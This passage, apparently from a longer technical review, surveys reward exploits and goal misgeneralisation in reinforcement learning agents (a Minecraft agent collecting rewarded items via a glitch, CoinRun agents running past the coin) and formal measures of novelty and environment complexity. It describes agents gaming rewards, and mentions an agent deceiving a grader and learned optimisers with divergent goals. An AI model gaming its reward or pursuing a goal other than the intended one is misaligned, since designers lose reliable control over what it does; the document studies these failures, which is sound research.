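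Dharna and colleagues also describe a case from Minecraft which shows that prior knowledge can have the opposite effect. Researchers at OpenAI trained a network to imitate people in online videos of the game, then improved it with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for obtaining certain items. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without having been made. The item can't be used, but the agent still received the reward for it. The agent learned this trick and never learned to make a real crafting table, which it needed for a wooden pickaxe and everything after it.

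A second agent started from a network that had imitated only the first few minutes of play, when people repeatedly make crafting tables and simple tools. This agent did not come to rely on the glitch, which the researchers attribute to its already strong habit of crafting honestly. Once an agent can make real tools, it can earn much larger rewards later in the game, so faking a crafting table is no longer worthwhile. Both agents had the same glitch and rewards available, but only the second found honest crafting easy enough to discover that it earned more reward.

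### Varied training and the goals that agents learn

Training on more varied situations can also remove a misaligned strategy. The best-known test uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

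The reward in CoinRun was correct, unlike those in CoastRunners and the traffic simulation. The agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in every training level, so the agent couldn't learn from the reward which one the designer meant. This is the second gap that Ecoffet and colleagues describe, between what the training rewards and what the agent comes to pursue.

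The number of coins an agent collects can hide its failure to pursue them. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a program that moved right and jumped at random. Both mostly collected coins that happened to be in their way.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and doing so in a larger share of levels improved them further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were placed.

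Variety helped only when it separated the coin from the end of the level. The software generated a new layout for every level, and the agents in the 2023 follow-up trained on 100,000 of them, but the coin was always at the end. Even the right kind of variety may not help if there is too little of it. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and then let it appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

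In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. The rules and the reward hadn't changed, but the agents had learned to pursue keys as a goal, even when doing so reduced their reward.

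Langosco and colleagues point out that varied training is also a precondition for this kind of failure. An agent that trains on a few fixed levels tends to memorise sequences of moves and get stuck in a new level. Only an agent that has learned to handle many layouts can run skilfully to the wrong place. Making an environment more varied can therefore first create a capable agent with the wrong goal and later, if the variety is the right kind, correct that goal.

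They distinguish this from a more speculative danger that Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019, in which training produces a model that itself runs an optimisation process. The objective of that inner process may differ from the one the designer trained for. Such a model could show goal misgeneralisation, but an agent can learn to run right without any inner optimisation, so the CoinRun experiments are not evidence for learned optimisers.

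In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal if too few training levels distinguish that goal from the intended one. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that a fraction α of the levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, it can stop at this agent when α is no larger than ε.

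For example, if 2 per cent of levels are informative, an agent that ignores the coin need not lose more than 0.02 on average. Langosco and colleagues found that making 2 per cent of levels informative helped a great deal in practice. The two results are compatible because the theorem shows only that training could end with the wrong goal, not that it will.

The proposed remedy, as in PAIRED, is to choose training levels by regret, here the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. An agent that ignores the coin has the highest regret on levels where the coin is out of its way, so it will see more of them. An agent that can observe the whole level could in principle have zero regret on every level. If its regret is at most ε on each level, its average score on any mixture of those levels is within ε of the best possible, however rare the informative ones were at first. In small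 grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that current methods of this type resisted goal misgeneralisation better than random sampling, though not in every case.

With this method, the designer doesn't need to know in advance what wrong goal the agent might learn, but the software must be able to generate the informative levels, and the reward must be correct when they occur. If every level the designer can build has its coin at the right-hand end, no selection of them can teach the agent to pursue the coin rather than the right-hand end.

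## Measures of whether a system keeps producing novelty

For a long time, a system that has run out of new strategies can look the same as one that is about to produce another. In hide-and-seek, the seekers learned box surfing about 270 million games after the hiders learned to defend against ramps. A researcher who stopped the run in between would have thought the agents had finished developing new strategies. Researchers in artificial life have worked on measuring continuing novelty since the early 1990s, mostly to find out whether any program can match life on Earth.

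### Activity statistics and the shadow run

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard started from the idea that a useful innovation persists. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, attach a counter to every "component" of an evolving system. A component can be a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species, and the researcher has to choose before measuring. In the simplest version the counter *aᵢ*(*t*) is the age of component *i* at time *t*. Diversity, *D*(*t*), is the number of components that exist at that time, and mean activity is their average age:

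*A*mean(*t*) = (1/*D*(*t*)) · Σ *aᵢ*(*t*).

Some components last only by luck. To estimate how long luck alone can sustain a component, the researchers run a neutral "shadow" beside the real system. Each birth or death in the real run triggers one in the shadow, but there the software picks at random which individual reproduces or dies. Very old components are rarer in the shadow because selection protects none of them. Comparing the ages in the two runs gives a threshold beyond which a component probably survived because it was well adapted. New activity measures whether new components are still reaching that threshold. It is the total age of the components in a narrow band around the threshold, divided by *D*.

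Bedau and colleagues applied these statistics to fossils and to Echo, a model in which agents built from strings of letters fight, trade and mate. They subtracted the shadow's activity from Echo's and sorted the results into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Every shadow run, and Echo when mutation was almost absent or almost certain |
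| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation, frequent interactions and a fairly high cost of living |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

No run of Echo reached class 3, and Bedau and colleagues suspected that no other artificial system did either. But their comparison with life was uneven. They did not use a shadow run for the fossil data, because they took a family's presence in the record as sufficient evidence that it was well adapted. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones, which makes diversity seem to grow. The researchers acknowledge this bias and leave it to later work.

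A measure counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far grows at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would never stop growing. No finite run can show what happens in the limit. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019), in *The MODES Toolbox*, suggest fitting several mathematical curves to the data and using the limit of the one that fits best, which is better than judging a graph by eye but is still an extrapolation.

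Activity statistics can indicate novelty when old components are only surviving. Dolson and colleagues point out that if selection keeps a single component unchanged, the mean activity will rise forever, while that component's counterpart in the shadow soon dies out. A later version of the statistics uses the median age, which solves the problem unless selection preserves more than half the components in this way.

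In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley (1999) tried to pass the test with the simplest possible model. The third attempt used a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each containing a fixed 32-bit "host". Parasites, also 32 bits long, spread outwards from the centre, and a parasite could displace a neighbour if it matched the neighbour's host at least as well as the neighbour did. Diversity grew as the parasites spread, and new activity rose. Maley stopped the run when the grid was half full. The shadow model still showed more new activity than the real model at that point, so counting the result as a pass assumes that the two curves would later cross. Maley called the success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measure.

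Maley's fourth model had the opposite problem. Its hosts evolved too, so any parasite that did well soon met hosts that resisted it. Components appeared and disappeared quickly, and their ages looked much more like those in the shadow. An arms race may therefore score low on activity statistics, although arms races produced many of the new strategies in Tierra and Avida.

Maley deliberately stopped at half full, arguing that every system has a ceiling set by its space and energy, and that growth before the ceiling is what matters. Another approach is to enlarge the system and see whether the ceiling moves. Packard and colleagues describe such a test by Alastair Channon on Geb, an artificial world of evolving neural networks. As Channon raised the world's size and the permitted number of neurons together, the complexity of the most complex individual kept rising, but only logarithmically,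 so each doubling added about the same amount of complexity.

### Change, novelty, complexity and ecology

MODES, the toolbox that Dolson and colleagues built, does not need a shadow run. Its filter marks every individual at one time, waits *t* generations, and keeps only those that still have living descendants. In a population of *N* individuals without selection, one individual's descendants typically take about 2*N* generations to make up the whole population. Selection shortens this time, and Dolson and colleagues found that *t* = *N* filtered well enough.

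They also reduce each genome to the sites that matter. The software replaces one instruction at a time with a blank and checks whether the organism becomes less fit. Let *F* be the set of components that pass the filter now, *F*′ the set that passed at the previous check, and *S* the set of all that have ever passed. The four measures are then:

- change, the number of components in *F* that are not in *F*′;
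- novelty, the number in *F* that are not in *S*;
- complexity, the largest number of useful sites in any component of *F*;
- ecology, the Shannon entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each component's share of the filtered population.

Ecology is zero when one component makes up the entire population, and it rises with the number of components and how evenly the population is divided among them.

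Dolson and colleagues first tried the measures on populations of 200 strings, mostly of 20 bits, with fitness rules that make the value of each bit depend on its neighbours. Penalising strings for resembling one another raised change but not novelty at the end of the run, because the populations kept returning to strings that had appeared before. Only a high mutation rate reliably produced novelty at the end. It also lowered complexity, and Dolson and colleagues explain that random drift kept new lineages alive for longer than *t*. If so, some of the noise passed through the filter and was counted as novelty.

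In Avida, the complexity measure clearly distinguished two environments. When programs could gain only by copying themselves, complexity rose, fell and levelled off as they became more efficient. When they could also earn rewards for performing logic functions, complexity kept rising. However, the measure misses redundant code because it tests one site at a time. If a genome contains two copies of a useful routine, blanking either one does no harm, so neither copy counts, and a fragile genome can seem more complex than a robust one.

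### A worked example

Suppose eight simulated boats evolve in a racing game like CoastRunners, and a researcher logs each boat's strategy at five checks. The strategies are driving the course (A), following another boat around it (B), circling in the lagoon to collect points (C), pushing rivals off the course (D), and going through a gap in a wall straight to the finish (E).

| Check | Boats using each strategy | Change | Novelty | Entropy (bits) |
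|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 4, B 4 | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | A 4, C 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A 2, B 2, C 2, D 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A 2, C 4, E 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | C 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At check 3, both B and D are absent from the previous check, so change is 2. But B had appeared at check 1, so novelty is only 1. The entropy at check 4 comes from shares of ½, ¼ and ¼:

½ · log₂ 2 + ¼ · log₂ 4 + ¼ · log₂ 4 = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5.

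By check 5 the exploit in the lagoon has taken over, and all three figures are zero. Mean activity, however, rises from 2.7 at check 4, when A, C and E have ages of 4, 3 and 1, to 4 at check 5, when only C survives. A researcher watching for bursts of novelty would have had to look at check 2, when circling first appeared.

These figures omit the filter. A simple version would count a strategy only if some boat still used it at the next check. Only A and C would then count, and total novelty over checks 2 to 4 would drop from 3 to 1. The record would no longer show the gap in the wall, which may be the flaw the designer would most like to know about. Filtering out short-lived components makes sense in biology, where most mutations are failures, but in a search for exploits, even a strategy that two boats used once is evidence that the wall has a gap.

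### Counting the courses that agents solve

Enhanced POET, the follow-up to the algorithm that creates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, introduced a measure called the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the run's past and present agents when the algorithm created it, and if some agent later solved it. The count eventually levelled off with the original way of describing courses, but kept rising with a more flexible description that could generate a much wider range of terrain.

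The measure usefully excludes courses that are too easy for any earlier agent, so a course that only looks different does not raise the count if an old agent can already run it. Impossible courses do not raise the count either, because no agent ever solves them. The measure therefore tracks challenges and abilities together, which novelty and entropy do not.

But a course counts as solved when the score is high enough, however the walker earned it. In the original POET, the agent that shuffled along on its knees still solved the flat course. If a flaw in the simulator carried walkers over every obstacle, the count could rise with each course that only the flaw made passable. The count also depends on the researchers' thresholds for "too easy" and "solved", so counts from systems with different scoring rules aren't comparable.

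### An observer who keeps learning

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make novelty depend on who is watching. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be designs, policies or anything else. An observer looks at them in order and learns to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts, and let E stand for an average over the system's randomness. The system is novel if

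for all *t* and all *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

It is learnable if

for all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. Some invented errors show the pattern:

| Artifacts seen so far | Error on the 20th | Error on the 30th | Error on the 40th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
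| 10 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Prediction gets harder across each row, as the artifacts lie further in the future, and easier down each column, as the observer sees more of what came before the same artifact.

The two conditions exclude the noisy TV. If the screen shows the same kind of random static forever, an observer who has learned that every pattern is equally likely will find later frames no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the observer may keep meeting novelty, but the old channels don't help predict the next one. Whidden's stored Pokemon screens couldn't be used to make this distinction.

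Hughes and colleagues illustrate the observer's role with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could never learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them, but an engineering student would find them both novel and learnable. Whether a system counts as open-ended can also change over time. AdA, an agent that practises on 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated 3D world, produced new abilities for about a month of training before novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended. The observer's memory also matters, since a person who reads ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and a longer history then stops helping with later articles.

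Taken literally, the learnability condition requires every additional artifact to improve the prediction of every later one, so a single irrelevant artifact would break it. Checking it would also mean averaging over many copies of the system. In practice, a researcher would have to settle for a trend in one model's prediction errors.

### Useful information and growing complexity

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without getting any better at anything. Their definition, published in June 2026, asks how much an agent must know to earn what it earns. They work with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, without knowing at first how good each action is. If θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, the bit-equivalent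 of an expected reward ρ is

*B*(ρ) = the smallest *I*(θ; *A*) among all ways of choosing an action *A* that earn at least ρ on average.

The mutual information *I*(θ; *A*) measures how strongly the choice of action depends on the facts. If one button earns ρ on average whatever the facts are, *B*(ρ) is zero. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time.

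Most familiar bandit problems fail this test. A choice among 1,024 actions can carry at most 10 bits of information, so the bit-equivalent can't grow past 10 bits no matter how long the agent learns. Even infinitely many actions aren't enough if their values are unrelated, because the bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that passes this test, equivalent to an endless row of switches. At each step, the agent may turn on any finite number of them. Each switch has a hidden value, and the reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise. The values average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16 per cent of the switches are worth turning on. An agent that knew the values of *n* switches could turn on the good ones and expect to earn about 0.083*n*, and there is always another switch to learn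 about. An agent that considers only a fixed number of switches stops making progress. Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent guesses the values from current evidence and takes the best action for that guess, also fails, because the best action would be to turn on infinitely many switches, which is not allowed.

A boat that circles in the lagoon collects points without limit, but it needs only the same small amount of information on every lap, so by analogy the definition would sensibly not count this as open-ended learning. However, the formula uses whatever reward the environment gives, so an agent that learned ever more elaborate ways to deceive a grader would count if each one earned more reward than the last. The theory also covers only bandits so far, in which actions have no effect on later situations.

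Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, use neither an observer nor a reward. For a system that passes through states *M*₀, *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on, and a measure of complexity *C*, they first require that

for every time *t*, there is a time *t*′ with *C*(*M*ₜ′) > *C*(*M*ₜ).

A common choice for *C* is the length of the shortest program that produces the state. But a program that lists every string of bits in order (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on) then passes, because most long strings need long programs. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore add a stronger version in which complexity may not fall significantly, and they combine this version with measures under which random strings are simple. The list fails the stronger version when it reaches simple strings, such as a long row of zeros.

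They then prove that any computable system that passes the stronger version must be undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every question of a certain kind about its future. This links open-endedness to a form of unpredictability, but the definition is of little use for scoring a real run. It assumes an unlimited supply of states, whereas a deterministic program with fixed memory must eventually repeat itself. It also depends on the length of the shortest program, which no general method can compute. Designers can also be surprised without undecidability, as with the circling in CoastRunners, which anyone who had thought about the reappearing targets could have predicted.

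### Different kinds of new

A count of novelties gives the same weight to a slightly longer leg as to the first wing. Taylor distinguishes three kinds of novelty by their effect on a researcher's description of the system. This description is a model whose concepts come from a more general "meta-model".

| Kind of novelty | Effect on the description | Example from evolved virtual creatures |
|---|---|---|
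| Exploratory | The current model already covers it | A limb of a new length |
| Expansive | The model has to change, but the existing concepts suffice | Walking on legs, where creatures had only slithered |
| Transformational | The researcher needs a new concept | Flight, where creatures had only moved along the ground |

How a novelty is classified depends on how the system is described. Box surfing was arguably transformational if the description of hide-and-seek had agents moving only across the floor or up a ramp, but it was closer to a new combination of known moves if the description already let agents push themselves while off the ground. Taylor fixes the description at the start of the run, so a second major innovation still counts as transformational. Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues, whose scheme he adapts, update the description after each major innovation.

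Transformational novelty is also the hardest kind to measure automatically. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) argues that an open-ended system will eventually behave in ways its current model doesn't cover, so any measure based on that model will fail. Bedau and colleagues recognised a version of this problem in 1998: a researcher who counts genotypes would miss a new kind of entity made of many genotypes. They answered that large innovations usually show up at other levels too. A count of cell types, for example, would have jumped when multicellular life began. This is reasonable for life, but an exploit can be a single unusual action that leaves no trace at other levels.

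### Systems that pass and measures that disagree

In 2019, Arend Hintze claimed that his very simple system, which endlessly produces trivially different entities, met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. He concluded that the field should define complexity and diversity properly and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, supports the search for precise definitions of both but defends open-endedness as a goal.

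The trivial cases (Maley's parasites, Hintze's entities and the list of strings) all pass because they keep producing items that differ by the chosen measure but in no other way that anyone cares about. One response is to let a learning algorithm decide what counts as new. Packard and colleagues cite a study of patents in which a new cluster of inventions counted only if it was distinct enough for such an algorithm to detect. The observer in Hughes and colleagues' definition has a similar role, and would soon learn to predict the list of strings. In both cases, the researcher still chooses which features the algorithm tries to learn.

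López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, criticise activity statistics because the choice of components is arbitrary, and MODES for being tied to particular systems, with some measures that make sense only in Avida. The first complaint is fair, and Bedau and colleagues largely concede it. The second is overstated, because Dolson and colleagues also tested MODES on strings of bits, and they report that Lisa Soros used an early version in Chromaria, counting species by their colours. She found strong evidence that three of the proposed conditions for open-endedness were necessary there. One of these was the creatures' ability to choose where to act, which the 2014 and 2016 experiments had not tested. But each new system still needs its own definition of a component and of a useful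 site, so the numbers are hard to compare across systems.

López-Díaz and colleagues propose an alternative measure, Ω, that needs no components. It follows a system through its states and rises when the system settles into one long cycle, leaves it and settles into another. Ω is close to zero for a system stuck in a single cycle and for pure noise. A system that did something new at every step would also score zero, because it would never settle into a cycle. They present Ω only as an indicator of one kind of novelty.

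Even good measures of different qualities may disagree. In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) used DISHTINY, a simulated world where cells can collect more resources by forming groups. They evolved 40 populations for 101 periods of three hours each, then chose one to study closely because its groups had grown into an unusual asymmetrical shape. They identified ten distinct body forms in its history. They measured complexity much as MODES does, by counting the instructions that contributed to fitness. To measure adaptation, they ran 20 contests between each period's most common genome and the previous period's population, and recorded a gain if the newer genome won more than 17.

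Moreno and colleagues found that novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely related and sometimes diverged. They studied one population, chosen for its odd shape, so the result doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that none of the three can be used to measure the others. Such measurements are also delicate. The simulation slowed as the organisms evolved, so the last three-hour period contained less than a quarter as many updates as the first. A drop in novelty per period could therefore simply mean that less evolution had taken place. The researchers also stripped genomes of instructions that seemed to have no effect, but in 21 cases the stripped genome then lost in competition with the original.

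### Novelty, intention and surprise

None of these measures accounts for what the designer wanted. In the boat example, swapping the descriptions of A and C would turn a takeover by an exploit into a takeover by racing as intended, yet every number in the table would stay the same. This is not a problem in artificial life, where the experimenter often has no particular outcome in mind. In safety research, somebody still has to look at each new strategy and decide whether it is misaligned. The change and novelty measures can help show when to look, provided the filter is short enough to keep strategies that appear only briefly.

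Of these measures, the definition by Hughes and colleagues comes closest to capturing surprise, because it includes an observer with expectations. Suppose the observer's error is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the observer gave to what happened. A designer who had read about CoastRunners might give the boat's circling a probability of 1/4, and one who hadn't might give it 1/1,024. The circling would then surprise the first designer by 2 bits and the second by 10, but its contribution to change, novelty and entropy would be the same for both.

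This measure doesn't exactly fit unanticipated strategies, for which the relevant error is ℓ(0, *T*), the error of an observer who has not yet seen any of the run. Hughes and colleagues focus more on how the error changes as the observer learns. A designer could estimate ℓ(0, *T*) by writing down predictions before training starts, but those predictions would include no probability for a strategy that nobody thought to list.

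The observer must also choose in advance which features to predict. The StarCraft agents' handover to the built-in player would not have surprised an observer who predicted only their scores, but one who predicted the units' positions would have noticed them running out of the controlled area.

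## Measures of how complex an environment is

Measures of open-endedness, such as change and novelty, can be calculated only after a run. A designer choosing between environments would rather have a measure that is available before training starts, and researchers have proposed several. Some count what an environment contains, some measure how much an agent can control, and some estimate how hard the reward is to earn. Researchers mostly developed them to test intelligence, motivate robots or explain why learning succeeds, so they may or may not help to predict exploits.

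### Size and length of description

The simplest measure is the number of states. Another is the number of action sequences an agent could try. With *A* actions at each of *T* steps, there are *Aᵀ* sequences, so five actions over 20 steps give about 95 trillion.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested how well such counts predict the difficulty of learning. They used a program to list every state in each of 155 environments from standard benchmarks, including short stretches of Atari games. Some environments had more than 100 million states. They then trained PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, for five million steps on each environment.

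The size of an environment predicted PPO's performance poorly. In environments where PPO found the best policy, its training time had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with a worst-case estimate based on *Aᵀ*, and 0.26 with the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. In 63 per cent of environments, the worst-case estimate correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed, compared with 61 per cent for always predicting success.

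A large environment can also have a short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment μ is

*K*(μ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ.

Legg and Hutter used it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to define intelligence as performance across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ).

Here *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* points out that changing the programming language changes *K* by at most a constant. That constant could still be larger than the difference in *K* between two small environments. No general method can compute *K*, and *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing it with a version that also accounts for a program's running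 time.

Even knowing *K* exactly would help little in predicting what agents will do. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. Adding a detailed simulation of the table and the weather outside would raise *K*, but the best guess would still be one. More generally, Hernández-Orallo (2013) notes in *Complexity distribution of agent policies* that very simple policies can earn high rewards in some very complex environments.

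### What an agent can control

An agent in a huge world may be able to change very little of it. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it for a situation *s* as

Emp(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*),

where *A* is now the agent's action or sequence of actions, *S*′ is its later observation, and the maximum covers every way of choosing *A*. The mutual information *I* measures how much the observation reveals about the action. If every action has a predictable result, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

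Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and observes its own position. On open floor, one action can lead to five different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corridor it can lead to only three, which gives about 1.6 bits. Now put a box in the cell to the agent's east, with free space around it. The box makes no difference to the one-step count if the agent can push it, but it does over two steps:

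| Situation | Outcomes after one step | Outcomes after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 (1.6 bits) | 5 (2.3 bits) |
| Open floor | 5 (2.3 bits) | 13 (3.7 bits) |
| Box the agent can push and see | 5 (2.3 bits) | 16 (4.0 bits) |
| Box the agent can push but not see | 5 (2.3 bits) | 13 (3.7 bits) |
| Box the agent can't push | 4 (2.0 bits) | 11 (3.5 bits) |

Of the 16 outcomes, 11 leave the box in its original place, four move it one cell east, and one moves it two cells east. An agent that steps east and then back ends where it began, but it has moved the box. An agent that can't see the box can't distinguish this from standing still. Salge and colleagues describe the same pattern over five steps. A box that the agent could push and see raised empowerment nearby, and a fixed box lowered it whether or not the agent could see the box.

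Empowerment therefore depends on movable objects, such as the boxes in hide-and-seek, and on the agent's senses as well as the map. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of the interface between agent and environment. Unlike POWER, empowerment requires no assumption about the agent's goals. It also does not show which of the 16 outcomes a designer would dislike.

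Empowerment depends heavily on how many steps ahead it is calculated. Over too few steps, a distant box does not affect it. In a 10 × 10 maze that Salge and colleagues discuss, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to between 11 and 46 reachable cells. Over 100 steps the agent could reach every cell from anywhere, so empowerment would be about 6.6 bits throughout the maze. An agent that could observe every action it had taken would also have the same empowerment everywhere, because each sequence of actions would lead to a different observation. The log of button presses weakened the power-seeking theorems in a similar way.

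Empowerment is also notoriously hard to calculate, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021). The usual version fixes the sequence of actions in advance. The version in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets the agent adjust its later actions to what it has seen, which gives a value at least as high.

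### How hard the reward is to earn

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, measures difficulty by the simplest policy that does well enough:

difficulty(μ) = min { *L*(π) : E[*R*(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }.

*L*(π) is the length in bits of policy π written as a program, *R* is its score between 0 and 1, and ε is the largest shortfall from a perfect score that the designer will accept. Difficulty ranges from almost zero for a task that no policy can fail to infinite for a task that no policy can pass. A variant adds the logarithm of the number of computing steps, since a short program may take a very long time to run. Zhu and Van Roy's bit-equivalent has a similar purpose, but measures the information an agent needs about its environment rather than the length of its program.

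Finding the shortest acceptable policy can require an enormous search. Hernández-Orallo quotes an estimate that computing the complexity of a single 15-symbol program in an earlier test required running over two trillion programs. He argues that test designers need to do this only once, and that a few tasks of known difficulty are better than thousands of useless ones.

Random sampling is cheaper. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, generate neural networks with random parameters θ, run each one many times without training it, and record the total reward *R* of every run. Policy information capacity is

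PIC = *H*(*R*) − E[*H*(*R* | θ)],

where *H* is entropy. It is high when different policies earn different rewards and each policy earns much the same reward every time. If half the policies always score 1 and the others always score 0, PIC is 1 bit. If every policy scores 1 or 0 by the toss of a coin, rewards vary just as much overall, but the choice of policy doesn't affect them and PIC is zero.

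PIC treats control over low rewards and control over high ones alike. The researchers therefore define a variant, POIC, which replaces *R* with a yes-or-no variable. The probability of "yes" for a run with total reward *r* is exp((*r* − *r*max)/η), where *r*max is the best possible total and η sets how quickly the probability rises as *r* approaches it.

Furuta and colleagues tested the measures on 12 standard control tasks, using 56,000 random networks and 1,000 runs of each. Policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) correlated at 0.807 with the average score of a range of learning algorithms, compared with 0.372 for the variance of the rewards. Twelve tasks are a small sample, and the researchers caution that a measurement made before training may miss difficulties that appear later.

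The effective horizon, which Laidlaw and colleagues propose, comes from a very simple planner. At each step of a game, the planner tries every sequence of *k* actions and completes each one *m* times with random play. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average total, and moves on to the next step. Over a game of *T* steps this takes *T*²*Aᵏm* steps of play. If *mₖ* is the smallest *m* that finds the best policy at least half the time, the effective horizon is

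*H* = min (*k* + log *mₖ* / log *A*),

with the minimum taken over *k*. The best setting of the planner then needs *T*²*Aᴴ* steps.

*H* is about as long as the game if only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, but it is small however long the game lasts if every correct action earns one. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, the worst-case estimate is about 10²⁵ training steps. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that *H* is at most 10.2, which lowers the estimate to about 184 million training steps. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

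Across the benchmark environments, estimates based on *H* had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's training time and correctly predicted its success or failure in 86 per cent of cases. One reason is that in 104 of the 155 environments, the best action was always the one with the best average result when followed by random play. PPO solved 80 of those 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

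The effective horizon also depends on the reward and the agent's starting policy, so in principle it can account for intermediate rewards or prior knowledge. Its predictions of how added rewards would change training time correlated only moderately with the actual changes (0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for another algorithm, DQN). The original version requires a deterministic environment and a complete table of it. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to environments that include chance.

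All these measures of difficulty take the reward as given. Furuta and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their measure captures only how easy the reward is to optimise, not whether it reflects success at the real task. An exploit that is easy to find and scores very highly can therefore make a task look easy, just as a simple intended solution can.

A designer could try to distinguish the two by calculating the difficulty once with the proxy reward and once with the true reward. Suppose the shortest program that satisfies the proxy has 40 bits and the shortest that does what the designer wants has 200. Then some policy earns an acceptable score without doing the job, and it is much simpler than any policy that does the job. But this comparison requires a true reward that a computer can calculate, and designers often use a proxy because they don't have one.

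### Comparing environments by their agents

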